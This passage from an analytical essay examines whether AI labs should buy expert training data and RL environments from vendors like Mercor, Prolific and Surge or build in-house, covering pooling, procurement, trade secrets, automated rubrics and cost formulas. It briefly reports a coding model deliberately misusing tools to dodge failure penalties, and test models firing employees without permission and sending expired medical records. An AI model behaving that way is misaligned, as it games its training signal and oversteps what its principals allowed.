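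Jemma White, chief operating officer of Prolific, makes a milder case in Asplund's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, an interview for Sacra. Prolific began as a way to recruit people for academic research and now has about 200,000 active participants. White said that labs often keep their own pools of annotators, but that these lack the reach and diversity of an outside pool, so the answer to whether labs build or buy is "almost always both". Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says much the same about training environments in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*. She says all the big labs build their own but also look to outside suppliers because the work is so complex.

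Invisible and Prolific would lose business if labs rejected this argument, and Li's firm invests in start-ups. Mercor has even more at stake because it sells mostly to model makers. A researcher at one of the newer labs had less to gain, and told Barber and Denain that "it's not easy to find people to oversee this data construction". Labs can hire a vendor to provide those people.

Invisible also cites Anthropic's budget as proof that in-house teams cannot keep up. Anthropic builds some environments itself, yet its leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information. But a budget for environments can also pay for a lab's own builders, and a lab may buy heavily only until it has hired enough of them.

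### Uneven demand

A full-time pharmacist whose lab has only ten hours of useful work a week for them costs four times as much per useful hour as one who is always busy. A vendor can divide the same pharmacist's hours among several labs.

Suppose five labs each need an average of 1,000 hours of work a month from tax accountants, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the need varies) of 600 hours. A lab that wants to cover a month one standard deviation above its average needs 1,600 hours available. If each lab arranges this separately, the five need 8,000 hours available in total.

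If one vendor serves all five labs and their needs are independent, one lab's busy month will often coincide with another's quiet one. The vendor has to cover the average total of 5,000 hours plus one standard deviation of that total. Because the variances of independent needs add, that standard deviation is 600 × √5, or about 1,340 hours. The shared pool therefore needs about 6,340 hours, 21% fewer than the 8,000 the labs would need separately.

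The pool also runs short less often. If the labs' needs follow a bell curve, it will be too small in about one month in six. Separate teams would each be short just as often, so at least one lab would be short in more than half of all months, usually while others have accountants to spare. If the accountants earn $100 an hour whether or not they have work, idle time in a month of average demand costs $300,000 with separate teams and $134,000 with the pool.

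The gain shrinks when labs want the same experts at once. The table shows how the pool grows with the correlation between any two labs' needs. The correlation is 0 if the needs are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

| Correlation between labs' needs | Hours the pool must cover | Saving on 8,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,340 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 6,900 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 7,320 | 8% |
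| 1 | 8,000 | None |

Labs probably need similar kinds of data at about the same time. White said that AI companies had spent the previous 12 to 18 months concentrating on linguists, scientists and people with PhDs, and Barber and Denain's interviewees expected office work to be the next area of growth. The labs compete, so when one lab's models improve at tax, the others have a reason to order tax data too. Their orders may still fall in different months, because the labs train their models on different schedules.

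A vendor benefits more from customers whose needs don't depend on the labs' plans. Prolific, for example, also serves academics and companies doing market research. Handshake was supplying six labs by June 2025, according to TBPN's *Handshake CEO Garrett Lord* (2025), and could draw on 500,000 people with PhDs. Most environment start-ups have at most three customers, so they gain little from pooling demand.

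A lab that could contract with accountants directly wouldn't save on idle pay by using a vendor, because contractors already aren't paid when they are idle. Katya, the content marketer in 凤凰网's feature, had been on the project for two days when it stopped. A few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. Katya had been relying on the money to cover the first and last months' rent on a flat.

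Pooling still helps in this case, but less. If each accountant can work 40 hours a month, the five labs need 200 accountants on their separate lists, while the pool needs about 160. The labs' work averages 5,000 hours a month in total, so each accountant gets about 31 hours a month from the pool, compared with 25 from a single lab. The vendor has fewer people to recruit and vet, and people who get more work are more likely to be available next time. Accountants could also join all five labs' lists, but each would then have to be vetted five times.

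The full saving applies only compared with a lab that employs its experts, as xAI does with some of its tutors. The saving would matter more if courts ruled that vendors' contractors were employees, because a vendor with many customers would have less waiting time to pay for than a lab that also had to pay for it.

### Buying from many suppliers

Labs can also keep prices down by making vendors compete. Kourabi and Patel believe that this is why Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Suppose a lab wants a copy of a tax program, and each start-up's cost of building it is between $200,000 and $400,000, with every cost in that range equally likely. The start-up with the lowest cost wins by bidding just below the second-lowest cost. The average price is about $333,000 with two bidders and $231,000 with 12, and the winner's average profit falls from about $67,000 to $15,000.

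A thirteenth bidder would save the lab only another $2,000 or so, and the lab would have to explain its requirements to one more company and check that company's work. A lab that already has a system for managing suppliers can handle more of them. Even so, labs could keep buying from vendors for years while most vendors make very little money.

Having several suppliers also limits the damage when one of them fails. If each vendor has a 20% chance of delivering late, a lab that gives one vendor the whole order has the same chance of receiving nothing on time. Splitting the order equally among four vendors whose delays are unrelated reduces that chance to less than 0.2%, though it raises the chance that some part of the order is late to 59%. In practice the delays may be related, because many experts work for more than one vendor.

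Labs have already had to switch suppliers at short notice. White said that when customers left Scale after Meta's investment, some of the work went to Prolific and some to other vendors. Meta could pause its work with Mercor without stopping all its outside data work. A lab can switch much faster if it has already tested the alternatives.

Ordering similar tasks from two vendors also lets a lab see which is more careful. Faults can be hard to spot even in widely used tasks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, after checking 138 of its tasks and finding serious problems in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅.

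Labs differ in who does the buying. At Google DeepMind, according to Kourabi and Patel, researchers in different teams choose their own environments, and The Information reported the same practice at some labs. A researcher who has just found a weakness in the model can order data to fix it without waiting for a purchasing department. But two teams may each pay $20,000 for a copy of the same website without knowing what the other paid.

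Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI, which has a central data team, uses fewer vendors than Anthropic but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse to train later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, so the lab benefits from keeping a record of what it already owns. A central team can also offer a vendor a larger order in return for a lower price.

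The central team also sees the lab's total spending on data, so it can more easily judge when the lab could do the work more cheaply itself. OpenAI's move to build its own human-data team fits that pattern, although one case is weak evidence. When dozens of researchers each spend a few hundred thousand dollars, none spends enough to justify hiring permanent staff.

### What companies will not hand over

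Brendan Foody of Mercor argued at a conference in October 2025 that labs need vendors because other companies will not give labs their data (Zeff, 2025, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*). His example was Goldman Sachs, which might not like a model that could do the work it charges clients for. Labs therefore hire people who used to work at such firms and are willing to teach a model how the work is done. Mercor finds these people and pays them up to $200 an hour. The full title of a July 2026 podcast with Osvald Nitski, Mercor's chief product officer, also includes the claim that large companies are scared to work with frontier labs (20VC, 2026, *Mercor CPO on Revenue Concentration from Frontier Labs*).

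Many companies probably do feel this way, which suggests that labs need former bankers. But a lab can hire them without a vendor, as OpenAI has done. A vendor is more useful when the lab wants a few people from each of several hundred kinds of firm.

Some companies also share willingly. Shopify and Stripe probably worked with OpenAI because they earn more if AI agents can use their services. Others will sell for the right price. Mercor advertised for a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase", and told Zeff that a few had accepted. In China, a complete record of someone doing a task at work can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500, according to 虎嗅.

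Mercor also hopes to sell to the companies that Foody describes as fearful. He told the conference that firms in law, finance and medicine would want help training AI agents on their own data. But a bank that won't show its methods to OpenAI may hesitate to show them to a company that earns most of its revenue from OpenAI and its rivals.

Foody's argument also relies on a distinction between what employees know, which he says belongs to them, and what their employers own. A former banker who explains how to check a merger model is using a skill, but one who uploads the bank's model may be handing over the bank's property. Mercor tells its contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces. Some contractors still have day jobs, however, and Foody conceded that, with so many people, "there are things that happen".

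### Contractors' real files

OpenAI and Handshake went further and asked contractors for files from their real jobs. WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* revealed the project in January 2026 and reported that OpenAI wanted to compare its models with professionals. In one example, a manager at a luxury concierge company had to draft a two-page plan for a family's week on a yacht in the Bahamas, and the file was a real itinerary made for a client.

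OpenAI left contractors to remove confidential details themselves. It also accepted invented examples if they showed how the contractor would realistically have responded. OpenAI and Handshake declined to comment to WIRED.

In eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026), intellectual property lawyer Evan Brown says OpenAI is putting itself "at great risk" by trusting contractors to decide what counts as confidential. He asks whether labs would take the time to look for trade secrets that slip through. Contractors take a risk too, because sharing even a cleaned-up file could break a confidentiality agreement with a former employer.

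Files can still contain confidential information after contractors delete the names. An accountant could remove every client's name from a tax memo but leave in the firm's own method for valuing a partnership, without knowing that the firm considers it a secret. If contractors uploaded 10,000 files and missed something confidential in 1% of them, OpenAI would hold 100 files it should not have. Getting the files through Handshake may not protect OpenAI, since a company can also be liable under American trade-secret law if it had reason to know the material was improperly obtained.

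OpenAI considered buying records from companies that had closed down, but dropped the idea because it worried that it could not fully remove personal information. If labs come to see former employees' files as equally risky, they will have to pay experts to invent realistic ones, which would take more hours of the expert work that vendors sell.

### Distance from the workforce

A lab that buys through a vendor usually has no contract with the people who do the work, so workers have sued the vendors over misclassification. The lab can also end a project without announcing redundancies. Katya never learned which lab was behind the project, so she could not have complained to it.

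This protection weakens as the lab takes more control, because workers whom a lab closely instructs and monitors can more easily argue that it is also their employer. Contractors' work for OpenAI, for example, passes through Feather, OpenAI's private platform, according to Kourabi and Patel. A lab that rents experts from a vendor and manages them itself keeps the flexibility but loses some of the legal distance. Using a vendor also doesn't keep the lab's name out of the news, as WIRED's report on OpenAI and Handshake showed.

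### A second opinion

Labs also use outsiders to check their own annotators' judgment. White said that some labs come to Prolific when their in-house annotators have not got the right answer, or when they need a group of people that their own pool lacks. Suppose a lab has trained its staff accountants to prefer short answers. They may all mark down a long explanation of a tax rule that an ordinary taxpayer would find clearer. Because they agree with one another, the lab might not notice the problem until it asks people who have not seen its guidelines.

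These checks can be quick to arrange. White said that a lab can use ten of Prolific's participants one day and a thousand the next, and often gets results within hours. He said that vendors that manage whole projects can take weeks or months. Nathan Lambert had trouble with this kind of delay at Hugging Face. White also expects regulators to require more outside validation within five years, though Prolific would profit from such rules.

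A lab needs far fewer judgments for checking than for training. If it sent vendors one answer in twenty and rated the rest itself, it would still use both in-house and outside ratings, as White predicts, but vendors would lose 95% of its rating work.

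## The argument that paid human work will shrink

A lab could also have a model do the rating, and then neither a vendor's contractors nor the lab's own staff would be paid for it. Some investors expect models to take over most of the work. Selina's Stack, a newsletter that set out the cases for and against Mercor in late 2025, reports that sceptics see paying experts as a temporary stage in AI's development. They point to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise its own answers against written principles, which reportedly needed few human examples. If they are right, it matters much less whether labs or vendors employ the experts.

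### Models that grade

Marking answers becomes very cheap once someone has written a rubric. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model using 402 prompts, a fifth of them held back for testing, with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each. A language model marked the answers, at a cost of about $12 for the whole run. Even with only one answer per training prompt in each of the five rounds, it would have made about 12,000 yes-or-no decisions. At a minute each, experts on $100 an hour would have charged about $20,000.

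The number of test answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. But the average training score started falling after the third round, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Rao and Callison-Burch took the criteria from AdvancedIF, a test that Meta built with Surge AI. According to Surge's blog, human experts wrote every prompt and rubric in it. The model therefore replaced the people who grade answers but not the people who write the criteria. Vendors still lose grading work, because filling an order for preference data means paying people to judge every answer.

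### Models that write the questions

A rubric can take an expert ten hours or more to write, so labs would save much more by automating the writing. Researchers at the vendor Handshake have tried this in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). Their system starts by having a model write five draft rubrics for a question. It also collects answers from a strong model and a weak one, and a judge checks each answer against each criterion. If 80% of the strong model's answers meet a criterion about state tax residence and only 30% of the weak model's do, the criterion scores 50 points, the difference between the two. The system keeps the draft with the highest average score.

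The system then looks for gaps in the rubric. In one step, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists what the answer still lacks. Each relevant omission becomes a new criterion. Finally, the system deletes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one by over ten percentage points, and any that an evasive answer could satisfy.

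To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight other models with both the generated rubrics and expert-written ones. They measured how similarly the two ranked the answers, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average across four sets of tasks was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method, so the generated rubrics often ranked answers differently from the experts' rubrics. Experts make mistakes too, and the team left out one set of chemistry tasks because it found faults in the experts' rubrics.

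The team also used generated rubrics to train a small model on 1,204 health questions. They tested it on 500 other questions, marking its answers against doctors' criteria. The model's score rose by 20.5%, which was 4.5% better than training with the rival method's rubrics. The experiment didn't include a model trained on doctors' rubrics, so it doesn't show how much a lab would lose by doing without the doctors.

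The automated version still used some expert input. The system could read an expert's example answer for the health questions and an expert's step-by-step reasoning for finance and law. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found with older models that rubrics a model wrote using a reference answer consistently worked better for training than rubrics it wrote without one. Tkachenko and colleagues advise having experts review every generated rubric. Handshake could benefit from this advice by selling the reviews, but the modest agreement with experts supports it. If a review took two hours, the expert time per rubric would still fall by 80%.

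Models can also write the questions. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took raw text of the kind used in pretraining and turned each document into a question and answer with a weighted rubric. Filters then removed questions that made no sense without the document, answers that strayed from it and faulty rubrics, leaving 100,000 questions with rubrics in ten fields. At $200 each, the bottom of the range that labs were paying for a training task in early 2026, buying them would have cost $20 million.

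The human contribution to ARES was mostly the documents, which people had written for other purposes. The method should therefore work best on published knowledge. But labs hire accountants partly for what they haven't written down, such as which of a client's figures to distrust.

Simulated workplaces are harder to produce, but models now build those as well. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that created 1,000 environments with their own databases, for training models to use software tools. DeepSeek created thousands of environments for its V3.2 model. Automation has gone furthest in coding. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Scale-SWE in which one AI agent sets up the software, another writes the tests and a third writes the description of the problem. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break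 a working computer setup so that the model has something to repair. People supplied the original software in these cases, but no vendor had to recruit them.

### Marking by program

In code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer without a human or model judge. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for maths tasks might be shrinking. A researcher told them that many coding solutions may pass the tests while some reflect better design decisions. Somebody still has to judge the design or write a rubric for it.

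Labs also need difficult coding problems. In September 2026 Surge AI reported training Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, on 1,700 of its coding tasks. The model improved on every outside test Surge tried, by 7.6 to 20 percentage points on the three Surge named. At $200 to $2,000 a task, 1,700 tasks would cost a customer $340,000 to $3.4 million. Surge wants to sell such tasks, and it did not say how the model would have done with machine-written ones.

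Automatic marking is now spreading to office work. In HANDBOOK.md, another Surge test, a program checks whether a model has followed a company's policies. The marking costs almost nothing, but the preparation took a lot of skilled time because experts wrote the handbooks, which run to as many as 124 pages.

### Learning from users

Customers can also supply training data without anyone paying them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions to the model's work. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions and turns the reactions into rewards. It then adjusts, tests and releases the model, sometimes within five hours. In a trial that compared versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied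 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's staff still had to stop the model from cheating. At first they threw out any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make such mistakes on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits. The staff changed the rewards both times.

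Training on user feedback depends on users knowing whether the work is good. Programmers can see whether the code runs, and shoppers show their preferences by what they buy. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training on purchases and on instructions customers give during a chat, without human annotators. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on users' remarks and their earlier conversations. But a taxpayer who receives confident, wrong advice may thank the model for it and learn of the error only months later, when the tax authority writes.

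An accountant using a model at work would notice an error in its output and correct it. Those corrections are close to what a vendor sells, and the accountant's employer has already paid for the time. Labs could replace a lot of paid expert work this way if employers let them train on the corrections, but many companies don't want to share their methods.

### Harder to stump

Experts also have more trouble finding tasks that models can't do. A linguistics expert told The Information that while helping to train OpenAI's o3 in 2024, they could write three or four tasks a week that the model failed, but only one or two when they worked with GPT-5 in 2025. If the hours stayed the same, each useful task took roughly twice as long to write. This is one person's recollection about one subject, and the expert may have used up their best ideas on o3.

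Both models came out in 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. No similar count for a 2026 model has come to light, but vendors' tests give a rough idea of what remains difficult. When Surge AI published its HANDBOOK.md test in June 2026, no frontier model scored above 25%. In the test, models fired employees without permission and sent insurers expired medical records. In July, OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 model scored 30.7% on Surge's test of professional documents. Surge designs these tests to be difficult, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at ordinary office work.

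The newest tests give models a whole job. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) places them in tax, law and accounting workplaces. The accounting part, released in December, requires them to investigate messy records, notice problems nobody has pointed out and recognise when to leave an entry alone. An expert can still find tasks like these, but setting one up takes far longer than writing a linguistics question.

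Pay is weak evidence of the same change. The Information described a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions such as how to test thousands of genetic variants on a limited budget. Each question took about two hours, so it paid about $200. Mercor's tax listing offered $700 a task, which would be seven hours' work at the same hourly rate. The two jobs differ in subject and in what the expert had to produce, so the comparison is rough.

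### Hours, prices and useful tasks

A lab's spending on experts depends on how many useful tasks it buys, how many hours each one takes and what an hour costs. Better models add hours by making difficult tasks harder to find, but they can also save hours by drafting tasks for an expert to check.

Suppose a lab buys 1,000 tax tasks a year, each taking five hours, and the vendor charges $150 an hour. The table compares that year with three scenarios for the next year, all of which assume the hourly price rises to $180.

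| | Hours per useful task | Tasks bought | Total hours | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| Tasks are harder to find, and the lab orders somewhat fewer | 10 | 600 | 6,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Tasks are harder to find, and the lab orders far fewer | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | $720,000 |
| Models write drafts, and the lab orders twice as many | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $720,000 |

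In the first of the three possible years, the lab gets 40% fewer tasks but spends 44% more. The vendor reports strong growth even though experts are running out of ways to stump the model. Spending falls only if the lab orders fewer than 417 tasks. In the last row, the lab gets twice as much data while experts work a fifth fewer hours.

Labs are less likely to cut orders deeply when expert time gets more expensive, because computing makes up much of the cost of each task. Using Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, the full cost of a tax task would rise by a third, from $3,150 to $4,200, when such tasks become harder to find, even though the cost of the expert's time would more than double. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research in 2026, roughly double the previous year's amount, according to Barber and Denain. A lab with that budget can absorb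 a large rise in the price of a good task, as long as the task still improves the model.

Mercor's figures show that its contractors' hours have risen much more than their hourly pay. Mercor (2026) reports paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025 and more than $2 million by March 2026. At its average pay, which hardly changed between October and January, that is about 18,000 hours a day, rising to about 23,000. Sacra's estimate of Mercor's revenue for October 2026 implies around 50,000 hours a day, at an average of $110 an hour. If that estimate is right, pay per hour rose by 29% over the year and hours nearly tripled. Some of the added hours came from rivals, especially Scale.

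Paid expert hours at Mercor rose in 2026, but that doesn't settle whether the work will shrink later, because labs also buy more hours when each task takes longer to find. Vendors don't publish the number of tasks that labs accept or the hours spent on each, which would show whether labs are buying more tasks or more hours per task.

### Mechanical Turk as a precedent

Simple labelling shows how paid data work can disappear. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace where people labelled data, transcribed recordings and answered surveys, often for a few cents a task. More than 500,000 workers signed up. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) recalls starting in 2015, when a serious illness made it necessary to work from home. Others who depended on the site included single parents, carers and people with disabilities.

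Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026 and announced in late August that the site would close. It shut on 30 September (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Most of the workers Kauffman came across had heard the news from one another, because only a fraction of them saw the notice on the site.

Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, which noted that AI had taken over some of the simple tasks. Workers had been handing tasks to AI for years. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of workers did so, which meant their customers were in effect paying a person to pass the job to a model. Some demand remained until the end. TechRadar's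 *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reported that insurance and travel firms were looking for replacements. Amazon may have just lost interest in a small business. Appen, whose revenue had fallen four years running by 2025, is better evidence that the decline went beyond one website.

The precedent of simple labelling fits individual kinds of expert work quite well. Once a model can answer ordinary bookkeeping questions, labs have no more reason to buy those answers than to buy pictures labelled "cat". The precedent fits the whole trade less well, because labs keep changing what they ask experts for as their models improve, whereas labelling a cat remained the same job. Spending on human data grew while simple labelling declined, though most of the money went to different people from those who had done the labelling.

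Vendors got through that change by hiring more skilled workers, but they may not be able to do so again, because few people are more expert than a senior tax accountant. They can still assign longer tasks, combine several specialists on one project or move to subjects in which models remain weak. Changing subjects is easy for a vendor, which can recruit pharmacists when labs stop ordering tax work, but the accountants can't change professions as easily.

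## What a lab would save by doing the work itself

As long as labs need paid experts, a lab that replaces its vendors no longer pays their margin but takes on the costs that margin covered. Whether it saves money depends largely on how much it was spending with them, and most figures for that spending are forecasts or leaks.

### What labs spend on data

Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the year from September 2025. The amount they actually spent is not publicly known.

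Two sets of forecasts for OpenAI's data spending point in opposite directions. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's undated article *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million "this year", falling to $200 million a year late in the decade. The two may measure different things, since "acquiring training data" could mean mostly licences for published text. The lower forecast may also be older, from before labs began buying so many environments.

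Estimates for the whole market disagree too. Insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put labs' spending at more than $10 billion in 2025. *A Stargate for Data*, a later essay by willdepue, estimates that vendors take in about $7 billion a year, not counting what labs spend on their own data teams. Spending on those teams and on licences for books and news archives could explain the difference, or one of the estimates could be wrong.

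Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Press coverage of the prospectus gives figures for computing but none for outside data providers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent another $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

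Anthropic can have spent at most about $5.6 billion on data in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The remaining $5.6 billion also had to cover salaries, sales, offices and everything else. A budget of $1 billion a year for environments would be $250 million a quarter, or less than 5% of that remainder.

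The same budget would have been much harder to afford in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on computing. Spending $1 billion on environments would have used about a third of the remaining $2.9 billion, which also had to cover all salaries.

OpenAI's accounts don't list data spending separately either. The audited figures for 2024 in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* divide costs under only four headings: cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Research and development came to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, and $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing. If OpenAI spent the $1 billion it had planned for experts and environments, that was about 5% of its research and development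 spending.

### Data against computing

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion data budget is 2.5% of that. This slightly understates data's share, because the budget was for a period when Anthropic's computing bill was smaller. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, and nine months of the data budget would be $750 million, or 4% of that. For OpenAI in 2025, $1 billion was about 9% of what it paid Microsoft from its research budget.

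Zhu and Kang reach a very different answer in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Using the combined 2024 revenue of Scale, Surge, Mercor, Labelbox and other vendors as the cost of data, they found that it was 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year. They also looked at MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model whose final training cost about $500,000 in computing. The roughly 140,000 samples it learned from would have cost $14 million at an assumed $100 each, or 28 times as much.

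Zhu and Kang state that they count only the final training run of each model, which leaves out earlier experiments. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of MiniMax's accounts, the company spent $142 million on computing for research in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 300 times the cost of M1's final run. Data costing $14 million would be about 10% of that. Vendors' revenue also includes sales to customers that train none of the six models. Zhu and Kang's ratio is useful for reproducing one finished model, but a lab looking for savings has to consider its whole budget.

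Willdepue expects labs' spending on data to roughly match their spending on computing, and to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. The free text on the internet is running out, Willdepue argues, and the knowledge that models still lack is inside companies or in people's heads, where it costs money to collect. OpenAI's own forecast implies a much lower total. If five labs each spent the $8 billion that OpenAI forecasts for itself, they would spend $40 billion.

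### The break-even point

Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year with vendors that keep a third of it, as Mercor did in the second quarter of 2026. The vendors keep about $165 million, and the other $335 million pays for the work. If the lab took over, it would still pay the $335 million. It might spend another $65 million on recruiting and vetting the experts and processing their pay, and $40 million on a permanent team and its software, for example $30 million for 100 people and $10 million for software. That would total $440 million, saving the lab $60 million a year.

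The general formula is:

yearly saving = S × (m − c) − F

A lab that does the work itself saves the vendors' gross margin (m) on what it spends with them (S), but takes on its own overhead (c, as a share of S) and the fixed cost of a team (F). It breaks even when S × (m − c) = F. In the example, m is 33%, c is 13% and F is $40 million, so the lab breaks even at $200 million of vendor spending a year.

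These inputs are illustrative. There is some evidence for the margin, but no lab has published its overhead or the cost of its data team. Innodata, a rough guide to the overhead, spent 24% of its 2025 revenue on selling and administration. A lab would not need salespeople, so about half that share is plausible. The table varies the inputs.

| Change to the example | Break-even spending | Saving at $500 million a year | Saving at $2 billion a year |
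|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $60 million | $360 million |
| Vendors' margin is 27%, as Mercor's was in 2025 | $286 million | $30 million | $240 million |
| Vendors' margin is 46%, as Mercor forecasts for 2027 | $121 million | $125 million | $620 million |
| Lab's overhead is 25% | $500 million | None | $120 million |
| Fixed cost is $100 million | $500 million | None | $300 million |
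| 27% margin, 25% overhead and $100 million fixed cost | $5 billion | Loss of $90 million | Loss of $60 million |

A lab can get its vendors' prices by asking for quotes, but it will not know its own overhead until it has run a team for a while. At $500 million, an overhead of 25% instead of 13% would eliminate the whole saving.

Even in the good outcomes, a lab would save little compared with what it spends on computing. Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter ran at about $40 billion a year. A saving of $60 million is 0.15% of that, or about 13 hours of spending. The largest saving in the table, $620 million, is about 1.6%.

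With the original inputs, the formula gives a saving of $1.56 billion at OpenAI's forecast of $8 billion a year, but no saving at its forecast of $200 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training models through 2030. If that covers five years, the average is nearly $88 billion a year, and a $1.56 billion saving would be less than 2% of it.

The formula also assumes that the lab could make everything it buys at the vendor's cost. That is wrong for products that a vendor sells to several labs. The tax problems that a vendor sells for $150,000 a copy, for example, would cost the lab $200,000 to make. A sensible lab would keep buying such products. If they made up a fifth of its $500 million of spending, only $400 million would be left to bring in-house, and the saving would fall from $60 million to $40 million.

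A lab could save about as much by bargaining. If its vendors cut their margin from 33% to 23% and paid experts as before, the $500 million of work would cost about $435 million. This would save $65 million without the lab hiring anyone, provided the vendors believed the lab was ready to leave.

### When a task is faulty

An in-house team that made more faulty tasks than the vendors would also waste more computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They started with the $15 that xAI charged for a million tokens of Grok 4's output, reasoning that a lab gives up that income when it uses its computers for training. They assumed that each attempt at a task would use 500,000 tokens, worth $7.50, and that the model would make 64 attempts per training run, worth $480. They also assumed that the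 lab would use each task in about five runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

At the time, attempts at the hardest tasks averaged around 100,000 tokens, which puts the lifetime cost nearer $500. The higher figure assumed that attempts would become five times longer within a year, the growth Epoch AI had observed. Other assumptions matter as much. The price of Grok 4 includes xAI's profit, and if an attempt cost a lab only $1, the lifetime cost would be $320 a task. But the podcaster Dwarkesh writes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. A thousand attempts at $7.50 would cost $7,500 in a single run.

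Erdil and colleagues compared buying cheap tasks to "putting cheap tires on a Ferrari", and predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task to train their leading models. About halfway through that year, the people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task. The prediction was too high or too early, but the reasoning is still relevant to the choice between vendors and an in-house team.

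At $700 a task, $500 million buys about 714,000 tasks. Training on them, at $2,400 of computing each, costs $1.7 billion. Each extra percentage point of faulty tasks wastes about $17 million of computing and $5 million spent on the tasks themselves. The $60 million saving would therefore disappear if an in-house team made about three more faulty tasks per hundred than the vendors, and double if it made about three fewer. At the lower estimate of $320 of computing per task, the difference would have to be about eight per hundred to have the same effect.

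*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a model learning from ordinary text gets something to learn from every token, while in RL it may write thousands or millions of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. If the check is wrong, all that computing is wasted.

No published comparison shows whether labs' own teams make fewer faulty tasks than vendors do. Willdepue, citing personal experience, writes that vendors' quality control varies "massively", so the answer may depend mostly on which vendor a lab would replace.

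### Time and attention

A new team takes time to recruit experts and learn to manage them, and the lab keeps paying for computing in the meantime. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A lab that is waiting for data can move its computers to other work, but that work may be less useful.

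Being late to market could cost more. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, about $5.7 billion a month. If late data delayed a better model by a month and cut that month's sales by 1%, Anthropic would lose $57 million in revenue, almost as much as the example lab saves in a year. Kourabi and Patel say labs have outsourced so much of the work of copying websites, which takes a lot of routine programming, partly because doing it in-house is slow. Vendors can cause delays too, as Lambert found at Hugging Face, so a lab that already has a good team might save time by using it.

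The people who would run the team could do other work for the lab. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic brings in about $14 million of revenue per employee. If a team of 100 saved $60 million a year after covering its own cost, that would be $600,000 per person. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because hiring one more person does not bring in another $14 million. But the managers needed to set up the team are probably among those the lab would most like to have working on its models or products.

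### Paying for flexibility

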